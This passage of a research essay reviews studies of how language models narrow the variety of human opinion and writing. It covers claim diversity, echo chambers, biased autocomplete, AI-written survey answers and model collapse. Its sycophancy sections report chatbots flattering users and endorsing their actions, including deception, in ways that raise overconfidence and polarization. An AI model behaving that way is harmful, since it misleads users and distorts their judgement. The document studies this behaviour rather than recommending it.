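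Ghafouri is more hopeful in *The Variance Paradox*. The paper accepts that AI makes work within each field more uniform but proposes that this uniformity makes ideas easier to use in other fields. If models describe drugs for cancer and for Alzheimer's disease in the same standard terms, a researcher may notice that two compounds share a feature and combine the ideas behind them. Variety would then fall at first and later recover as people made new combinations. Ghafouri expects this only if people actively select from a model's output as raw material instead of accepting it as finished.

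Ghafouri supports the argument with historical parallels, such as the printing press, and with studies in which AI helped people connect distant ideas. No data yet show the predicted recovery. The decline that other researchers have measured is not evidence for a recovery, because we would see the same decline if variety never came back. Even if new combinations of ideas appeared, they would not replace what the Indian writers left out. A standard description of Diwali may be easier for an American to understand, but it may leave out the worship of Laxmi.

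## How models can act as echo chambers

Gray told Axios that AI systems risk becoming echo chambers because GPT returns an average. But an echo chamber usually means something that repeats people's own opinions to them. Hearing the same average should make people more alike, while hearing their own opinions may keep them different or move them further apart. A model could also act as an echo chamber over time, if its output changes what people write and developers then train new models on that writing. The evidence for these three possibilities is quite different.

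### One view returned to everyone

In the earlier example of tuning, people split 60/30/10 on a question and the tuned model's answers split 92/6/2. Someone who asks ten random people has a 65% chance of hearing the least common view at least once, but any user who asks the model ten times has only an 18% chance. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models often repeat a few standard answers even when a question has many valid ones.

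*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), the largest study of this problem, measured how much variety people get when they look something up. The researchers tested 27 models released between late 2022 and 2025 on 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, the Berlin Wall and K-pop. They gave each model 200 prompts per topic, such as a request for an essay. Another model split the answers into about 70 million separate claims, and a program grouped claims that meant the same thing. The researchers then calculated the effective number of claims, which counts a 60/30/10 split as about 2.5 equally common answers.

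Variety had increased over the three years in every family of models except Alibaba's Qwen, but every model still gave less varied claims than the first 40 Google results for the same topic. GPT-5 came closest, with an average of 2,621 effective claims compared with 3,110 for the search results, or about 16% fewer. The University of Copenhagen's press release on the study, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), puts GPT-5 at least 18.7% below Google, but that figure is how much more varied the search results were than GPT-5's answers. Wright and colleagues consider the gap a minimum, because 40 pages leave many rarer claims uncounted.

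Letting a model consult web pages before it answered raised the variety of its answers by about 70% on average. Larger models gave less varied answers, with about 20% fewer effective claims than medium-sized ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that larger models memorize more and so repeat the same material whenever someone asks about a topic.

These figures describe claims rather than opinions. A model that added more dates and names would score higher even if it always took the same side, so the improvement since 2022 may partly reflect more detailed answers. False claims also count towards the total. Few people read 40 web pages or ask a model the same thing in 200 ways, so the comparison describes what a whole population of users would see. One person who reads a single answer might well learn more than one who opens a single page.

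The study also gives some evidence about whose knowledge the models return. For topics connected with eight countries, the researchers checked whether the models' claims appeared in the English Wikipedia, the local-language one, or both. The English version was significantly better represented for five countries, and the local version for none. All the prompts were in English, so the results might differ for prompts in other languages.

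If a minority view rarely appears in a model's answers, users have little chance to be persuaded by it. In the experiments with blue slides, the minority influenced other people by repeating the same answer in front of them, but a view that appears in 2% of a model's answers doesn't get that kind of repetition.

### Each user's own view

A chatbot can also narrow what people hear by following their lead. In *Generative Echo Chamber?*, Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024) asked 115 Americans to research and write a short essay on one of three controversial topics: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities or the cancellation of student debt. Some participants used a simple web search that listed articles, and others used a chatbot based on GPT-4, with or without links to its sources. For each topic, all the systems drew on the same 47 documents, of which 18 supported the proposal,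 20 opposed it and nine were neutral.

In a further experiment, the researchers recruited 148 more people and gave them a chatbot that favoured either their own side or the opposing side. They compared them with the 75 people who had already used the neutral chatbot. The table combines the two experiments. The first two rows show the percentage of queries or sentences that favoured the participant's original view minus the percentage that went against it.

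| | Web search | Neutral chatbot | Chatbot on the user's side | Chatbot on the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1% | 16% | 43% | 12% |
| Sentences in the essay | 35% | 35% | 52% | 16% |
| Extra agreement with an article on the user's side (five-point scale) | 0.80 | 1.84 | 2.44 | 1.51 |
| Shift towards a stronger version of the original view (six-point scale) | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.08 |

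People asked the neutral chatbot more one-sided questions than they typed into the search engine. One participant told it that American colleges were overpriced and greedy and asked whether that wasn't the real issue. The difference was 16% of queries, which is only about half a query per person because participants made about 3.5 queries each.

Web searchers could also favour their own side by choosing which articles to open. On average they clicked on 4.48 articles that agreed with them and 3.28 that disagreed. The difference is about 15% of the clicked articles that took a side, almost the same as the bias in the chatbot users' queries. Chatbot users may have done some of their selecting when they wrote their questions, where web searchers did it when they chose from the list of results.

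The neutral chatbot didn't change people's stated opinions or make their essays more one-sided than web search did. Both groups reacted more favourably to a new article on their own side than to one on the other side, but the gap was about twice as large among the chatbot's users. The chatbot that took the user's side had clearer effects. It made people's queries much more one-sided, yet they didn't rate it as significantly more biased in their favour than users of the neutral chatbot rated theirs. The chatbot that took the opposing side led people to write more balanced essays but hardly changed the questions they asked.

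### Chatbots that agree too much

Sharma and colleagues instructed their chatbot to take the user's side, but models often do so without being told to. Researchers call this sycophancy, and it probably comes partly from alignment tuning, because raters tend to like answers that agree with them. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did, even when the users described deception or illegal behaviour. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

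In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) show mathematically that a sycophantic chatbot can mislead even a perfectly rational user. They argue that the chatbot chooses examples to fit the user's current guess, while the user takes them for independent evidence.

Suppose everyone starts out 60% sure of explanation A and 40% sure of explanation B. Accordingly, 60% of people tell the chatbot that they favour A, and the rest say B. Examples typical of A occur 80% of the time if A is true and 20% of the time if B is true. The chatbot therefore gives such examples to 80% of the people who said A and 20% of those who said B, or 56% of everyone. By Bayes' rule, these people become 86% sure of A. The other 44% become only 27% sure of it. Average confidence in A is

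0.56 × 86% + 0.44 × 27% ≈ 60%,

exactly where it began, but people who used to agree are now far apart. After many rounds, about 60% would be nearly certain of A and 40% nearly certain of B. The population as a whole has learned nothing, while each person feels better informed.

To test this, Batista and Griffiths asked 557 people to work out the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but most people guess something narrower, such as even numbers that increase by two. Over three rounds, participants stated a guess and saw another sequence that obeyed the rule. When GPT-5.1 chose the sequences without special instructions, 5.9% of participants found the rule, compared with 29.5% when the sequences came from a random list. GPT-5.1 also raised people's confidence about as much as a version told to confirm their guesses. The puzzle is a particularly hard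 case for an agreeable assistant, because examples that fit a narrow guess also fit the true rule.

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on political questions with 3,285 people. Short conversations with sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. One-sided facts caused the change in attitudes, and validation made the conversations more enjoyable. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased.

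This kind of echo chamber increases the differences between groups, whereas averaging reduces them. Suppose two groups of equal size have average opinions of 30 and 70 on a scale from 0 to 100, which gives a between-group variance of 400. If a model pulls both groups towards the overall average, to 40 and 60, the variance falls to 100. If it pushes them to 20 and 80 by agreeing with each, the variance rises to 900. Each person hears a narrower range of opinion in both cases, but society becomes more uniform only in the first.

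### What ordinary chatbots do to disagreement

The sycophantic chatbots in those political experiments were following instructions to affirm the user. Hedrih (2026), in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*, reports that the first experiment also included GPT-4o discussing gun control without instructions. According to Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, such standard models had no effect on political attitudes.

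Conlon and Schwardmann ran the most direct test of whether ordinary chatbots polarize people. They gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger and whether to support a public policy. After participants said which way they were leaning, some talked to a chatbot before deciding and others decided without one.

The chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the participant's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without the chatbot. When the researchers surveyed 249 experts about the experiment, 82% expected the chatbot to drive people further apart.

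A chatbot instructed to be more sycophantic brought people together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not push them further apart than having no chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann think users expect some flattery and discount it, but still learn from the facts and counterarguments that come with it. In decisions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations, so some of the disagreement it removed was due to error. Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the experiment's opening messages to 102 other models and found that their chatbot was about as sycophantic as the average.

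People don't seem to want unlimited agreement. Participants in the political experiments preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones, but Conlon and Schwardmann's participants found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable than the ordinary one.

On this evidence, ordinary chatbots are more likely to make people's decisions more similar than to make them diverge. Most of the 30 decisions did not involve a political party or an identity, though, and people may defend a position on abortion more firmly than a choice of investments. The experiment also measured only single conversations, while someone who discusses the same belief with the same chatbot for weeks is closer to the situation Batista and Griffiths describe.

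### Assistants that take a side

A model can also influence people's opinions when they haven't asked for its view. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* describes two experiments with over 2,500 participants, which Mor Naaman's team published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Participants wrote short essays on questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal or whether felons should be allowed to vote. Some wrote alone, while others received suggestions from a model that the researchers had told to favour one side.

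On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the model's position than people who wrote alone. Even people who accepted none of the suggestions were affected. Warning people that the AI could make mistakes did not prevent this effect. About three-quarters of the people who saw the suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced.

A shift in the average opinion doesn't show whether opinions became less varied. Suppose people average 3, the model's position is 5, and the average rises by half a point. If everyone moved up by half a point, the spread would stay the same. If everyone instead moved a quarter of the way towards the model's position, the average would rise by the same amount, but the standard deviation would fall by 25% and the variance by 44%.

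People may also change their minds mainly when a model disagrees with them. In an experiment from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more happy or more sad, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their own answer in 33% of trials where the AI disagreed and 0.3% where it agreed. If people changed their opinions at the same rates and a model always gave the majority view, a group split 60/40 would be split about 73/27 after each person consulted the model once.

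Biased assistants would make a whole population more alike only if everyone used assistants with similar biases. In an account of an earlier experiment by Naaman's team, AIhub notes that shifts in opinion could depend on which tools people choose. If supporters of two parties used assistants with opposite biases, each party could become more uniform while the gap between the parties grew.

### Surveys that people answer with AI

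Narrow answers from language models can also enter the data researchers use to measure human opinion. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero surveyed about 800 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting paid research participants. Zulkey (2024), in *AI-Generated Survey Responses Could Make Research Less Accurate*, reports that about a third had used a language model to help them answer open-ended survey questions. About a quarter did so sometimes and fewer than 10% very often. The most common reason was needing help to express their thoughts.

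The researchers then compared model-written answers with human answers from three studies that predated ChatGPT. People wrote more concretely and emotionally, and some described Black Americans, Democrats or Republicans in dehumanizing terms. The models' answers were consistently more neutral and abstract. Xu points out that a company surveying its staff about discrimination could conclude from model-written answers that there was no problem.

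If a third of the answers came from a model and all expressed the same average view, the measured variance would fall by about a third, even if nobody's opinion had changed. The actual drop is probably smaller, because most of these people used AI only occasionally and some used it to express a view they already held. The drop may also be uneven across groups, because participants who were male, Black, Republican or college-educated were more likely to report using AI. A researcher could mistake a group's heavier use of AI for stronger agreement among its members.

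If the "human" answers in a study partly come from models, comparing them with model answers will also understate how much variety models lose. Schaeffer and colleagues met this problem when they tried to collect metaphors about time from online participants. Researchers can reduce the problem by asking participants not to use AI, blocking pasted text or requesting voice recordings. Clearer questions may help too, since many participants said they turned to AI when they found the instructions confusing.

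### Training on the output of earlier models

Model-written text on the web can end up in the training data of later models. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) cites a 2024 *Nature* paper in which Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models collapse when they are repeatedly trained on generated data.

Chance alone can remove some variation. If 1% of texts express an opinion and a new model learns from 100 random texts, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it. If none does, later models in a closed loop can't recover the opinion. The spread of numerical answers shrinks too, because the variance within a small sample is on average lower than the true variance, by 10% for a sample of ten. Real training sets are so large that this loss would be tiny for common opinions. Alignment tuning and low temperatures are likely to remove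 much more variation.

Whatever the cause, small losses add up. If each round keeps 90% of the variance, ten rounds leave 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. Fresh human text changes the result. Let f be the share of human text in each round's training data, let human text have a variance of 1, and suppose that human and model texts have the same average. Then

new variance = f + (1 − f) × 0.9 × old variance.

The decline stops when the old and new variances are equal, which happens at

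f ÷ (1 − 0.9 × (1 − f)).

| Human text in each round | Variance after ten rounds | Level where the decline stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 0% |
| 5% | 48% | 34% |
| 10% | 58% | 53% |
| 20% | 72% | 71% |
| 50% | 91% | 91% |

A steady supply of human text therefore prevents a total collapse, and even a 10% share preserves about half the variance. But the calculation assumes that people vary as much in their writing as they did before. If human writing lost 20% of its variance because people wrote with models, every figure in the last column would fall by 20% too. If people imitated models a little more in each round, the variance would keep falling rather than settle at a fixed level.

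So far there is little sign of a runaway loop in the claims that models make. Wright and colleagues found more variety in newer models, even though model-written text was growing online. Developers select their training data and can filter out some of that text. But Patel and colleagues found that models from different companies were giving increasingly similar answers to creativity tests. Both trends are possible because a model can make more varied claims about a topic while its answer to a given prompt becomes more like its competitors' answers. Wright and colleagues warn that models that search the web could lose their advantage if the pages they find are also mostly model-written.

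### Whether groups need the variety

Zhivar Sourati, who led the study of rewritten Reddit stories and abstracts, and two colleagues make the broadest case for concern in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026). They argue that societies solve problems better when their members think differently, and cite research in which groups of people with different approaches outperformed groups of the most able individuals. If billions of people reason with the same few models, each person might do better while the group does worse.

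A simple case shows how this can happen. Suppose two people guess 20 and 80 when the true answer is 50. Each is off by 30, but their average is exactly right. If both adopt a model's answer of 60, each is off by only 10, and so is their average. In general,

(group average − truth)² = average squared error of individuals − variance of their guesses.

Advice that makes individuals more accurate therefore makes the group's average less accurate if it reduces the variance by more than it reduces their errors. The formula also shows that more variety doesn't help by itself. If people make wilder guesses without new information, their individual errors usually grow by about as much as the variance, so the group gains nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants became more alike and more accurate, but that doesn't show whether a group's combined answer would have improved.

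Sourati and colleagues acknowledge that too much diversity makes it harder for people to coordinate and communicate, and that a standard language can protect speakers of nonstandard dialects from prejudice. But standard writing can hide useful signs, such as the repetition and missing grammatical words that can be early signs of Alzheimer's disease. A doctor would not see these in a text that a model had polished.

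Their explanation is weaker where they say, like Wang and colleagues, that learning to predict text smooths over minority patterns. Alignment tuning and sampling are more likely causes. This matters for their prediction because developers can change tuning and sampling more easily than they can replace the text a model learned from.

There is also some evidence that cultures do not simply absorb whatever reaches them. The worldwide divergence in values that Palikot and colleagues mention happened even as more people gained access to the same media. This is only an indirect reason to doubt that uniformity is inevitable, because the divergence arose mostly before people used chatbots. Also, the Indian writers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment came to write more like Americans even though participants turned down most suggestions.

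Sourati and colleagues also argue that people had to absorb what they learned from books, schools and search engines and adapt it to what they already knew, whereas a language model can supply the finished argument. Its user may therefore skip one of the steps where differences between people arise. Whether this outweighs people's resistance depends on what happens over years of use, and Sourati and colleagues note that no studies have yet followed people's reasoning and memory for that long.
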